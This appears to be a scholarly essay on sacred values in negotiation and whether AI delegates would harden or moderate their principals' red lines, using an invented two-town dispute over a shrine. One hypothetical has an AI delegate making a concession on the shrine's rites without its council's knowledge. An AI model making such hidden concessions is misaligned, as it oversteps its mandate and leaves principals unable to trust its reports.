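# Whether AI delegates would harden or moderate their principals' non-negotiable demands

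## What makes a demand non-negotiable, and what would it mean for a delegate to harden or moderate it?

Parties to a negotiation sometimes declare that they won't give up a demand in exchange for anything. A religious community may say this about a holy place, a minority about a right, or a state about its recognition by an enemy. Psychologists have studied such demands as sacred values or protected values, and political scientists have studied them as obstacles to peace. AI systems that negotiate on someone else's behalf add the question of whether a demand stays the same, hardens or moderates when its holder delegates the bargaining to them.

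In an invented example, two neighbouring towns revere the same hill. It has a shrine at the top, an old cemetery on the slope, and below the cemetery a terrace where pilgrims used to camp. The eastern town has held the whole hill since a war thirty years ago, and the western town wants it back. The towns also disagree about river water and the tolls on a shared road. Each town council has appointed an AI system to settle all these disputes with the other town's system.

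Each council is a principal, meaning a person, group or state represented in bargaining by a delegate. Lawyers and ambassadors are delegates, and an AI delegate is an AI system with authority to make and accept offers. A delegate's mandate is the instructions and limits its principal gives it, including what it must ask about first. The eastern council might let its delegate settle water and tolls freely, require it to ask before changing visiting hours at the shrine, and forbid it to cede any ground on the hill. Ceding ground would then be a red line, a term the principal has told the delegate never to accept, whatever the other side offers in return.

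The eastern council's reservation value on water is the worst deal it would accept over no deal. If it would give up 30 percent of the river but not 31, its reservation value is 30 percent. The western town might still get more water by adding a side payment, which is money or another ordinary good that makes a concession acceptable. If the delegates find no terms that both can sign, the talks end in impasse, without agreement.

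### Sacred values and the kinds of trade-off

The eastern council could not give a reservation value for the shrine if asked. A sacred value is something its holder refuses to trade for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. In a definition quoted by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, Philip Tetlock and colleagues add that a moral community treats such a value as having "infinite and transcendental significance", so that even comparing it with everyday goods is forbidden. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used that term for values that resist trade-offs, especially economic ones, and proposed that these values come from rules about actions. On their account, people care about whether they take part in a transaction, not only about what results from it.

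Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) gives an example of such a rule. People who hold forests sacred say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if buying the shares would not affect the share price or anyone else's behavior. Council members who would never sign away the shrine may hold a similar rule, and it is unclear whether a delegate's signature would break it.

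Baron and Leshner also describe the trouble such values cause in a calculation. No amount of money makes up for any loss of a protected value, so its price in money is infinite. One infinite value outweighs everything else in the sum, and if two conflict, the calculation can't produce a decision. The towns are in roughly that position, because each has a limitless claim on the same hill.

*Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) explains why a mere offer can give offence. It describes four ways people organise their dealings: sharing without keeping accounts, as in a family; ranking, as in an army; taking equal turns, as in a car pool; and pricing, as in a market. Trades within any one of these are comparatively easy to understand, even when they hurt. People take offence when someone applies the terms of one to something that belongs to another, and the worst case is putting a market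 price on something a community shares. In a hypothetical example, an entrepreneur offers $3 million for a beautiful old cemetery, graves included, to turn it into a horror park, and raises the bid to $5 million when people resist. The higher bid doesn't help, because graves do not seem like something that should be for sale at all.

Fiske and Tetlock call this a taboo trade-off. In the terms that later became common, a taboo trade-off gives up a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money, a routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, and a tragic trade-off gives up one sacred value to keep another. Their article includes all three cases but does not set out the three labels as a scheme. A seller who picks the better of two cash bids makes a routine trade-off. The mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice* makes a tragic one when a camp guard forces her to choose between her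 two children.

For the eastern town, trading water for tolls is routine, but selling the terrace for $40 million is taboo. Giving up the terrace to end raids that kill the town's children is a tragic trade, which a council could make in grief without disgracing itself. Atran and Axelrod (2008) likewise observe in *Reframing Sacred Values* that people who are outraged by offers of money can sometimes accept putting one sacred value ahead of another.

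Some experimental evidence supports this. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being the US president and choosing between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. When participants regarded both programmes as protected, they called neither cut morally wrong in 66 percent of cases. But these conflicts were within one person's conscience, and a conflict between two parties, such as two towns that want the same shrine, is harder to resolve.

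### Indivisible stakes in the theory of war

Demands of this kind matter in the theory of war because they threaten an otherwise strong argument that some peaceful bargain always exists. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting wastes resources. In its example, two sides can divide $100 or, at a cost of $20 each, fight for the whole sum with even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both sides therefore do better than war under any split that gives each more than $30, and there are many, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

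More generally, let the whole stake be worth 1, let *x* be the eastern town's share and *p* its chance of winning a war, and let *c*<sub>E</sub> and *c*<sub>W</sub> be the towns' costs of fighting. If neither town likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, the eastern town prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>E</sub> to war, and the western town prefers any *x* below *p* + *c*<sub>W</sub>. As long as fighting costs something, there is a gap between these two figures, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. The range tends to be wider if the towns dislike risk.

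The argument assumes that the stake can be finely divided. Suppose the $100 stake is a shrine that two towns cannot divide. A town that yields gets nothing, which is worse than the $30 that war is worth to it, so neither will yield. A side payment could solve this: if the town that takes the shrine pays the other $50, both end up $20 better off than they would by fighting. But if neither town will accept money for a shrine, two rational parties might fight even though both know what it will cost them.

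Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue can lead to war but doubts that this explains many wars. He gives more weight to two other causes: secrets about strength or resolve that each side has reason to misrepresent, and promises that a side would later have reason to break. He argues that most disputes have several parts, and that states can pay one another, link issues, take turns or draw lots. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Even in the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates could have reigned in alternate years. Nobody seems to have proposed this, and Fearon thinks the reason is that it would have broken too many conventions to work at home.

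Powell (2006) goes further and argues that the bargaining range is not empty even when the issue cannot be split. In the shrine example, a coin toss gives each town the same even chance of winning as a war would, and saves both of them the $20. The remaining difficulty is getting the loser to honour the toss, and Powell puts commitment problems like this one at the centre of his account of why bargaining fails.

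So the obstacle seems to lie more with the people than with the object. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* similarly argues that disputants view homelands and holy ground as indivisible for political as well as religious reasons. By contrast, Dumper warns in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, writing about Jerusalem's Old City, that holy sites are unlike mineral deposits or farmland, which parties can exchange, divide or compensate for. These observations can both be true, since a surveyor could draw a boundary across the invented hill and the worshippers would still reject their share. Atran and Axelrod cite the real case of the Lakota Sioux, who are impoverished but have turned down hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they regard their claim to the land as a claim to their identity as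 a people.

A refusal that comes from the council members' convictions affects a delegate only to the extent that the mandate or the delegate's own training conveys it, whereas an obstacle in the shrine itself would affect every delegate. Some of the refusal may be lost when it is conveyed, and a cautious drafter may also add to it.

### Two sets of deals

A delegate hardens its principal's position when it refuses a deal that the principal would have accepted in person, and moderates it when it accepts a deal that the principal would have refused. The comparison must treat each deal as a final offer, with impasse as the only alternative. Otherwise, a delegate that turns down an acceptable offer to seek a better one would seem to have hardened the position when it was only haggling.

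Four deals might come before the eastern town's delegate:

- The towns use the shrine on alternate holy days, and the eastern town keeps the land. The council would accept this, and so does the delegate.
- The western town formally apologises for shelling the cemetery during the war, and the eastern town cedes the terrace. The council would accept. The delegate refuses, because the terrace is ground on the hill.
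- The western town pays $40 million towards a hospital, and a western official gets the final word on rites and repairs at the shrine. The council would be appalled. The delegate accepts, because no ground changes hands.
- The western town buys the entire hill for $200 million. The council and the delegate both refuse.

Under the same mandate and in the same negotiation, the delegate has hardened the council's position on the apology and moderated it on the hospital. The apology is a symbolic concession, an act in which a party gives up something it values but transfers little or nothing material. It had changed what giving up the terrace meant to the council, although the red line covered only the land. If the council learns about the western official after the signing, the delegate has also made a quiet trade, which is a concession on a sacred value without the principal's knowledge or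 approval.

The council and its delegate each accept two of the four deals, so an observer who counted only agreements and impasses would wrongly conclude that delegation had changed nothing. Average prices can be just as misleading, since a delegate may get excellent terms on water and tolls by giving away the rites at the shrine. To detect hardening or moderating, an experimenter has to know which deals the principal would have taken.

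### Three yardsticks for the principal's position

It is hard to know what a principal would accept, because the phrase can mean at least three things: what the principal says they would accept, what they would actually accept in the negotiation, or what they would endorse after reflection. The definitions of hardening and moderating use the second meaning, but a principal may care more about one of the others.

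A party's words differ most obviously from its conduct when it is bluffing. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often make false claims of protected values as a ploy, though they doubt that such claims are always posturing. A demand is pseudo-sacred if its holder declares it untradable but trades it when circumstances change, such as when the alternatives are poor. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* contrasts two cases. A Yavapai teenager, speaking of a dam planned on ancestral land, said that the land was a mother and that nobody sells a mother. The Lacandon Maya believe that felling a tree removes a star from the sky, yet they agreed with the Mexican government to a partial harvest of their forest, explaining that the deal kept as many stars in place as possible. The Maya were not obviously bluffing, and may have found terms that served their belief.

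Atran and Axelrod report that many policy makers think all sacred values are pseudo-sacred, because resources are scarce and nobody can give all their time, energy and life to one cause. They answer that an analyst can always redescribe a refusal as holding out for some larger benefit, such as eternal glory, but that doing so doesn't help predict anything. This is a fair reply to the claim about all sacred values, but it doesn't help a delegate decide whether the demand this council wrote this year is really non-negotiable.

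Baron and Leshner accept that people violate their protected values in practice, but point out that those people may regret the act and keep the value, so conduct in a negotiation doesn't settle whether a demand is non-negotiable either. They treat values as judgements that people endorse on reflection, and they tested how well protected values hold up under brief reflection. In one experiment, participants tried to think of benefits great enough to justify acts they had ruled out, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Among those who did this for half of the items, the share of protected answers fell from 48 to 34 percent on those items and hardly changed on the rest. In another experiment, participants found a counterexample for 34 percent of the protected values they reconsidered, and in 40 percent of those cases they stopped treating the value as protected.

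Most of the protected answers survived, but a substantial minority were first reactions. The participants were mainly students answering hypothetical questions, and someone whose grandparents are buried in the cemetery has presumably thought about it for longer. The experiments also involved no human or AI delegates, so we can only infer what they imply about delegation.

The yardsticks can give different results for the same delegate. Suppose the eastern council has always said it will not give up any of the hill. In a bad winter, with the treasury empty, it would sell the terrace if it were negotiating in person, and would be ashamed of the sale by spring. A delegate that refuses the money follows the council's words and its considered judgement, but hardens its position by the test of conduct. Now suppose the council, negotiating in person, would angrily refuse to swap the terrace for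 an end to the raids, but would come to see the swap as right once it had counted the lives. A delegate that accepts the swap moderates the council's position and goes against its words, but does what the council would endorse after thinking it over.

Some principals may want their written mandate to differ from what they would privately accept. Fiske and Tetlock describe a 1994 experiment in which participants played drug regulators deciding whether to allow a medicine that would save hundreds of people and kill some others. When they had to answer for the decision in public, they became much keener to postpone it and, where the rules allowed, to refer it to another agency. A council might appoint a delegate for the same reason, writing "never" into the mandate for its citizens to read while privately hoping that the delegate finds a way to sign a deal.

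## How do people respond to offers on issues they hold sacred?

A council that writes "never" into a mandate may mean it, or may be waiting for the right offer. Researchers have tried to tell the difference by presenting offers to people in the West Bank and Gaza, in Iran and in business-school classrooms, and recording how they react. No AI system bargained for any of the participants, so anything these studies imply about AI delegates is an inference.

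### Money and recognition in the West Bank and Gaza

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments inside surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. The settlers were Jewish Israelis living in the West Bank and Gaza, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, so the researchers compared different kinds of opposition.

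To find out who held an issue sacred, the researchers asked participants whether any benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving it up. Among the settlers, 46 percent said the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent said no benefit could justify giving up either Jerusalem or the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes and lands inside Israel. About 80 percent of the refugees said the same about the right of return. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. The rest strongly disliked the compromises but did not rule out accepting them for a large enough benefit.

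Each participant then read one version of a peace deal, which the researchers picked at random from three. One set written for the settlers went like this:

- **Taboo deal:** Israel gives up 99 percent of Judea and Samaria, the Israeli name for the West Bank, and takes in no Palestinian refugees. There are two states, one Jewish and one Palestinian.
- **Taboo deal with a material incentive:** The terms are the same, and the United States also gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
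- **Taboo deal with a symbolic concession:** The terms are the same and there is no money, but the Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them.

The Palestinian concession would change nothing on the ground, since the basic deal already keeps the refugees out of Israel.

Absolutists who read the deal with the American money were angrier and more supportive of violence against it than those who read the plain deal. Non-absolutists were less angry and less supportive of violence when the money was included, as we would expect if they simply added up costs and benefits. The same split appeared in all the experiments with students and settlers, and the absolutist refugees reacted like the other absolutists. Since the settlers divided almost evenly into the two types, a pollster who looked only at their average reaction might have concluded that the money made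 little difference.

In two of the six sets of deals, the incentive was a promise that the participant's people would live in peace and prosperity, free from attack, rather than money. Ginges and colleagues classed safety as a material benefit, and the promise backfired with absolutists much as money did. This casts doubt on whether the eastern council would see giving up the terrace to end the raids as a tragic trade. The promise may have sounded like a bribe because it included prosperity, or because the plain deal already offered peace. Either way, a delegate can't assume that its principal will see a trade as tragic just because the other side has offered security.

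Symbolic concessions lowered the absolutists' anger in all three groups. They also reduced the odds of extreme reactions (the chance that a reaction happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). A symbolic concession multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 0.518, the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25, and the odds of a refugee reporting joy at news of a suicide attack by 0.519. If 40 percent of a group reacted in the extreme way to the plain deal, a factor of 0.518 would reduce that to about 26 percent, and a factor of 0.25 to about 14 percent.

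The concession did not seem to make participants more confident that the parties would carry out the deal peacefully, which suggests that it did not work by making the other side look more trustworthy. In a later review, *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) report that a separate test found the concessions had no material value for participants. They suggest that such gestures work partly by reducing humiliation.

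### How much these experiments can show

The deals were hypothetical, although they resembled proposals that politicians in the region were discussing. Participants reported their feelings and predicted how many of their own people would support violence, but they did not have to accept or reject a deal. The results show that recognition reduced opposition, but they fall well short of showing that it produced acceptance, because someone who is less furious about a deal may still vote against it. Each person saw only one version, so the backfire is a difference between similar groups, not a measured rise in any individual's anger when money was offered.

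Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. But most of their p-values were below 0.01 and would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 even if doubled. The exception is the settlers' average support for violence after a symbolic concession, where the one-tailed value was about 0.06. The drop in intense support among settlers was clearer.

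A little evidence comes from real offers. Before Israel removed its settlers from Gaza, the researchers asked settlers about the compensation the government was offering. According to Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, they fiercely rejected it and became more willing to use violence against their own government. His team also offered people money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it, and used refusals of this kind to identify sacred values. The act had no audience and left no trace, so a refusal is hard to put down to posturing.

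Larger sums may cause more offence than smaller ones. According to the 2011 review, disgust grew with the size of the incentive, but each set of deals in the 2007 experiments compared one incentive with none. Better evidence comes from another survey described in the review, in which the team asked a representative sample of Palestinians in 2005 whether the family of a "martyr" could acceptably request compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. Participants generally found the request unacceptable, and more so as the sum rose, whether or not they approved of suicide attacks. However, the survey asked about compensation for a death, not a concession in a negotiation.

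### A newer sacred value in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme is much newer than the centuries-old attachment to Jerusalem and the Land of Israel, so researchers could use it to test whether a recent political demand could provoke the same reaction. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) described a deal to 75 Iranians in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. Half of the participants read a version that added $40 billion from the European Union. The researchers counted the programme as sacred for anyone who said that Iran shouldn't stop it no matter how great the benefits.

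Only eight people gave that answer. They predicted more anger among Iranians, and less approval, when the deal included the money. The difference in anger was highly significant, and the difference in approval narrowly missed significance. The researchers argue that a sample this small can only produce a significant result if the effect is large. That is true, but very small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, and a comparison between two groups this small is weak evidence on its own.

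A far larger follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked 1,418 of them about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up the programme in question. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added a threat of further United Nations sanctions if Iran refused. Reactions to the money and to the threat did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them.

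Fourteen percent of the people asked about energy held it sacred. Among them, adding money or a threat to the deal lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The effect on approval was barely significant on a one-tailed test. For nuclear weapons, which 13 percent held sacred, adding money or a threat did not backfire.

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the effect was specific to energy, which participants linked more closely to religious duty, national value and respect for Iran. That is plausible, since the government had defended its programme in those terms and many religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But only 75 people held weapons sacred, compared with 193 for energy, and the direct tests of whether the two issues differed were not statistically significant. The weapons group may have been too small to show an effect.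 If the difference is real, a person can refuse every trade on an issue without finding offers of money especially offensive, so a delegate couldn't infer from the refusal that such offers would offend.

In both Iranian studies, people without a sacred value reacted to deals that included money much as they did to the plain deal. In the 2007 research, by contrast, non-absolutists had responded more favorably when money was added. The evidence that money offends absolutists is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it makes a deal more acceptable to everyone else.

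The 2011 review lists further replications of the backfire among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, Muslims in India over Kashmir, and Hindus in India over the site of the Babri Mosque. These studies cover a wide range of places and issues, but members of one research network ran all of them using similar questions, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### When negotiators can't afford to refuse

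Other researchers think that many sacred values are pseudo-sacred, and that people trade them when they have to. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* by pairing 212 graduate business students for a role-played negotiation, in which one student represented a lumber company and the other a Native American tribe. The company had bought the right to harvest 100,000 pines in four groves on land the tribe held sacred. The pairs had to agree on how many groves the company would cut, whether it would clear them or cut selectively, and how many educational facilities it would sponsor for the tribe.

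Before the talks, some students wrote an essay about the principles at stake and were encouraged to be as passionate as they could. The others wrote a paragraph on how they would approach the negotiation. If the talks failed, the two sides would go to court, and the researchers told each student that their own side had either a 25 percent or a 75 percent chance of losing. Both students in a pair were given the same figure, so either both were confident or both were worried.

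Among confident pairs, 21 percent of those who had focused on principles reached an impasse, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Among worried pairs, the figures were 0 and 8 percent, and the difference was not significant. Each condition had about 25 pairs, so there were roughly five impasses against one among confident pairs, and none against two among worried pairs. When both sides were confident, focusing on principles also lowered the combined value of the outcomes and made students like and trust their opponents less. When both were worried, it had no detectable effect on these measures. Students with stronger views on the environment behaved much like the moderates.

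Tenbrunsel and colleagues take this to mean that people stand on principle when their position is strong enough to allow it. The scoring sheet suggests another reading. The tribe lost 800 points for each grove the company cleared and gained 400 for each educational facility. Its expected loss from going to court was 1,000 points with good prospects and 2,600 with poor ones. A representative with poor prospects could therefore let the company clear three groves, losing 2,400 points, get nothing in return and still do better than in court, while one with good prospects would do worse than in court by giving up just two on the same terms.

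So a worried representative who gave up some groves may have been protecting the others. The researchers point out that a poor alternative can threaten a sacred value more than a concession does. On that reading, the deal partly resembles the Lacandon Maya's partial harvest. It doesn't show that the tribe's representative would have sold a grove for cash if the forest had been safe. The scoring sheet also valued each sacred grove at two educational facilities, and someone who holds land sacred refuses to assign it that kind of value.

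The students had no ancestors on the land either, since they were representing an invented tribe. They were also in a negotiation class, where they may have felt they were supposed to reach a deal. Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect more impasses in real disputes. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management*, a summary of the study for practitioners, also says that real negotiators would probably hold more firmly to their principles. Because both sides always had the same prospects, the experiment can't show whether negotiators respond to their own alternatives, their opponent's or both.

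### How easily do protected values yield?

The other main support for the pseudo-sacred view is Baron and Leshner's work. They got some people to drop protected values by asking them to think of exceptions. In their first experiment, participants ruled out 57 percent of the acts they considered, however great the benefits. They could think of a counterexample for about half of these protected answers, but only 10 percent of all the protected answers changed, so many people apparently kept the rule even after recognising an exception.

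A second experiment allowed more qualified answers. In 28 percent of cases, participants said that an act was wrong as a general rule but that people should make exceptions when they were sure enough. In 38 percent, they still said that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. Some apparent absolutes were thus rules with exceptions, which a questionnaire without the qualified answers would have missed, but a large share were not. People also expressed fewer protected values when the harm was small or unlikely, which suggests that those who say "never" often have in mind a violation of a certain size.

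The kind of exception matters for bargaining. When Baron and Leshner sorted the counterexamples from one experiment, most traded like for like, such as lives for lives or species for species. Earlier questions in that experiment had described such trades and may have suggested them. Still, someone who would let one species die to save several others has not agreed to let it die for money. The field researchers never claimed that absolutists refuse every trade, and much of the flexibility in these experiments is therefore compatible with their findings.

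Atran replies more broadly that the pseudo-sacred view rests on what American students say they would do, whereas his team has studied people who fight, die and sacrifice their families for their values. The 2007 paper similarly objected to unrealistic scenarios put to undergraduates. This objection is strong against the role-play, where the stakes were invented and the students had no connection to the land. It is weaker against the general claim that people compromise on sacred values, because frontline fighters are also an unusual group, and most people who call something sacred will never face their choices. The peace deals in the field studies were also hypothetical, though the participants' homes and claims were real.

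Brain imaging provides some evidence on whether such people are secretly weighing costs and benefits. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group associated with Al Qaeda. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Regions that earlier studies had linked to weighing costs and benefits were less active when the men considered sacred values than when they considered other values. This fits the idea that they were following a rule rather than calculating. But these regions have other functions too, and the study had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how a typical town councillor decides.

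In a second part of the study, the men saw made-up ratings, presented as their community's, that were less militant than their own. In men who were sensitive to their peers' opinions, a brain region overlapping the one that had been less active for sacred values became active. Hamid and colleagues suggest that people may become more flexible about how they defend a sacred value, even if they keep the value.

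### Pressure from circumstances and pressure from an opponent

Among Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred, the threat of sanctions combined with an offer of money hardened opposition to a deal. This seems to conflict with the role-play, which suggests that such a threat would soften opposition because sanctions make a country's alternatives to a deal worse. The difference may be that the students' poor prospects came from a court, while the Iranians' came from the people demanding the concession. Someone who can give ground to circumstances without dishonour may still refuse to give in to a threat. None of these experiments tested that explanation, and because the researchers pooled threats with money, the evidence on threats alone is weaker than it first appears.

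Tenbrunsel and colleagues suggest asking parties to appraise their alternatives more realistically, since many overrate them. The eastern council may become more flexible if a mediator tells it that its treasury will be empty by spring. But it might become less flexible if the western town announced that it would empty the treasury itself.

### How demands become sacred, and stop being so

The Iranian case suggests that political rhetoric can help make a demand sacred within a few years. The government presented the nuclear dispute as a continuation of the struggle to nationalise Iran's oil half a century earlier. In the larger study, 15 percent of participants inside Iran and 10 percent of those abroad held the programme sacred. They were more religious than other participants and seemed closer to the regime. The researchers think that exposure to official rhetoric may explain these differences,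 but people who already supported the government may also have been more willing to adopt its language.

Exclusion and threat also seem to harden people's positions. Atran reports that when people felt socially excluded, they began to treat as sacred some values that had been important but negotiable. In a large Spanish sample, 12 percent of people both held democracy sacred and felt completely at one with their country, but only after researchers reminded them of terrorism. In a 2025 survey of 613 people in Taiwan who would help respond to an invasion, such as reservists and emergency workers, 49 percent met similar criteria. The two samples are too different to compare directly, but the Spanish result suggests that events unrelated to a negotiation can harden a demand.

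There is less evidence about how values stop being sacred. In a study of Spanish prisons, gang members became less attached to honour during their sentences, while convicted jihadists' attachment to their religion did not change. The study used how strongly prisoners identified with a value as a proxy for whether they held it sacred, so its evidence is only suggestive.

A value can also stay sacred while people change their minds about what it requires. In January 2025, after 15 months of war, Atran's team surveyed 500 people in Gaza. Most remained strongly committed to the right of return, national sovereignty and Islamic law. Yet most also thought that the realistic and acceptable ways to end the conflict fell short of eliminating Israel. Atran calls the right of return "non-negotiable but reinterpretable". Hamas leaders had told him years earlier that a token return of refugees, with an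 apology and compensation, might be enough to honour it. This suggests that people may accept money as redress for a wrong even when they would be insulted by an offer of money to give up a right.

### What a faithful delegate would have to reproduce

To respond as the eastern council would, a delegate would need to recognise that including $40 million for the terrace in an otherwise unchanged deal can make it worse. If the delegate just added the money to the value of the other terms, it would wrongly rank the deal with the payment higher. It has to anticipate that the council would feel insulted, even if it doesn't feel insulted itself. It would also have to give weight to an apology for the shelling of the cemetery, although the apology is worth nothing in water or tolls.

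The delegate should hold out more firmly when the town can do well without an agreement. When the alternatives are poor, it should look for terms that save as much of the hill as possible, but it should not assume that the council would respond the same way to a threat. If the council includes both absolutists and non-absolutists, the delegate has to know whose reaction counts, because the same payment could win over some members and enrage the others.

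## Do human representatives bargain harder or softer than the people they speak for?

Since the 1960s, researchers have run experiments on people who bargain for others, as lawyers, diplomats and union officials do. The results are mixed. Representatives who expect their own side to judge them tend to concede less than people bargaining for themselves, but principals also use delegates to do things they would not do openly. Most of these experiments concern money or points rather than holy places, and almost all the delegates are human, so any conclusion about AI delegates and sacred values is an inference.

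### The advantage of a stubborn delegate

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. One way is to send a delegate who cannot or will not accept less than the principal demands, so the other side must choose between a worse deal and no deal. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) lists this kind of commitment among the established explanations for why people delegate.

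Suppose that a water agreement would give the two towns 100 units of benefit to share, and that without it neither gets anything. Call the eastern town A and the western town B. Let *d*<sub>A</sub> be what A's delegate thinks no deal is worth, and *d*<sub>B</sub> what B's delegate thinks it is worth. These figures may differ from what the councils themselves think. If the delegates split the surplus evenly, each side first gets its delegate's figure for no deal, and then half of whatever is left. A's share is

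*d*<sub>A</sub> + (100 − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2 = (100 + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2.

| *d*<sub>A</sub> | *d*<sub>B</sub> | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | impasse | impasse |

When only A sends a delegate who thinks no deal is worth 40, A's share rises from 50 to 70. The delegate hardens A's position by refusing a share of 30, which the council would have accepted in person. The advantage disappears if B does the same. If both delegates instead think no deal is worth 60, they need 120 units between them but have only 100, so the towns lose an agreement that could have given each of them 50.

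Each council also has a reason to push further than 40. If B's delegate insists on 40 units, A does best by sending one that insists on 60, which gives A 60 units and B 40. If A's delegate insisted on 61, the talks would fail, so a council that slightly misjudges the other side's delegate can lose everything. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, trace this trade-off to an earlier article by Schelling, and add that in later mathematical models there is a risk of impasse even when the commitments are public.

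The strategy has some experimental support. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a study by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) of a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers earned more when they could pay a delegate to make unfair offers, because responders became more willing to accept such offers. This may have been because a refusal would also have cost the delegate money.

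A red line works like a very high value of *d* for every deal that crosses it. If only the eastern town's delegate is forbidden to cede ground on the hill, the western town has to look for terms that don't include that ground. If both delegates have orders to secure the whole hill, no offer of water can produce a deal. A council that holds the hill sacred would refuse to sell it even when negotiating in person, so a stubborn delegate adds little to its bargaining power. Such a delegate is more useful to a council whose demand is pseudo-sacred, because the delegate's orders turn a bluff into a real constraint. The council may regret that constraint if a bad winter makes it want to back down.

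### Instructions that the other side can read

Schelling's argument holds only if the other side can see the delegate's instructions and believes that the principal won't secretly change them. If B can't see the instructions, A can claim any figure it likes, and B has no reason to settle for 30. If B can see them but suspects that A's council will secretly relax them, B can wait for that to happen.

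An AI delegate might meet the first condition better than an ambassador could, since its instructions exist as text that the council can show to anyone. But that text proves little about the system that is actually bargaining, so the western town would need assurance that the delegate is following those instructions and no others, that the council has no private channel to it, and that nobody can replace it with a copy that has a softer mandate. The towns might ask a neutral party to hold both mandates and announce any change. Without some such arrangement, an AI delegate's stubbornness is less credible than that of a person with a known temper and a reputation to protect, because the delegate's instructions are easy to change.

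Showing the mandate also has drawbacks. The formula assumes an even split of the surplus, but if the western town can make a final offer and knows that the delegate will accept 40, it will offer 40 instead of 70. With a copy of the delegate, it could privately test thousands of offers to find the smallest concession the delegate would accept. In the dispute over the hill, it might find that the delegate would accept the deal in which the eastern town gets a hospital and a western official gets the final word on the shrine's rites, because no ground changes hands. And if the council has locked the mandate to make it believable, the delegate may have to refuse an apology that nobody foresaw when writing the mandate.

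### Answering to constituents

Representatives can also become stubborn without anyone planning it. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) defines accountability as the extent to which representatives must justify their actions to constituents, who will evaluate and reward them. In the experiments it reviews, accountable representatives generally made fewer concessions and used more threats and other contentious tactics. In one experiment (Benton, 1972), their negotiations also took longer and ended in more unequal outcomes.

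This seems to happen partly because representatives misjudge what their constituents want. Gruder found in 1971 that representatives thought their constituents cared much more about winning than the representatives themselves did. In a 1973 experiment by Benton and Druckman, representatives given no instructions about how to bargain behaved much like those told to compete. Adelberg and Batson (1978) found that accountable representatives preferred to share out resources by a rule they thought would please their constituents, even though another rule would have helped those constituents more.

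These effects are moderate. Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, pooled 25 years of bargaining experiments and expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation between representing a group and yielding less was 0.24. If half of all negotiators made a concession, that would mean 38 percent of representatives did so, compared with 62 percent of people bargaining for themselves. Representatives also took longer to settle, with a correlation of 0.26.

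Other features of a negotiation mattered more. Yielding had an average correlation of 0.39 with whether negotiators approached the talks competitively or cooperatively, and the same average correlation with whether they had prepared by planning strategy or by studying the issues. Druckman used these results to dispute Blake and Mouton's earlier claim that group membership was the main cause of competitive bargaining. The published version, Druckman (1994), adds that a competitive or cooperative approach had a particularly strong effect when constituents or the experimenter had communicated it to the negotiators. A council's instructions about how to bargain may therefore matter more than the fact that the delegate represents it.

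Results from individual experiments on representation ranged from −0.46 to 0.53. Druckman compared the strongest results with the weakest and concluded that representatives may be less willing to compromise when teammates are present, when they report to superiors, when there is no obvious compromise to settle on, and when they see the talks as a contest. Several such pressures together have a larger effect. In a simulated conference on industrial emissions, scientists and diplomats faced either a set of conditions that encouraged compromise or a set that discouraged it. The correlation with yielding was 0.59, compared with an average of 0.31 in experiments that varied one condition at a time.

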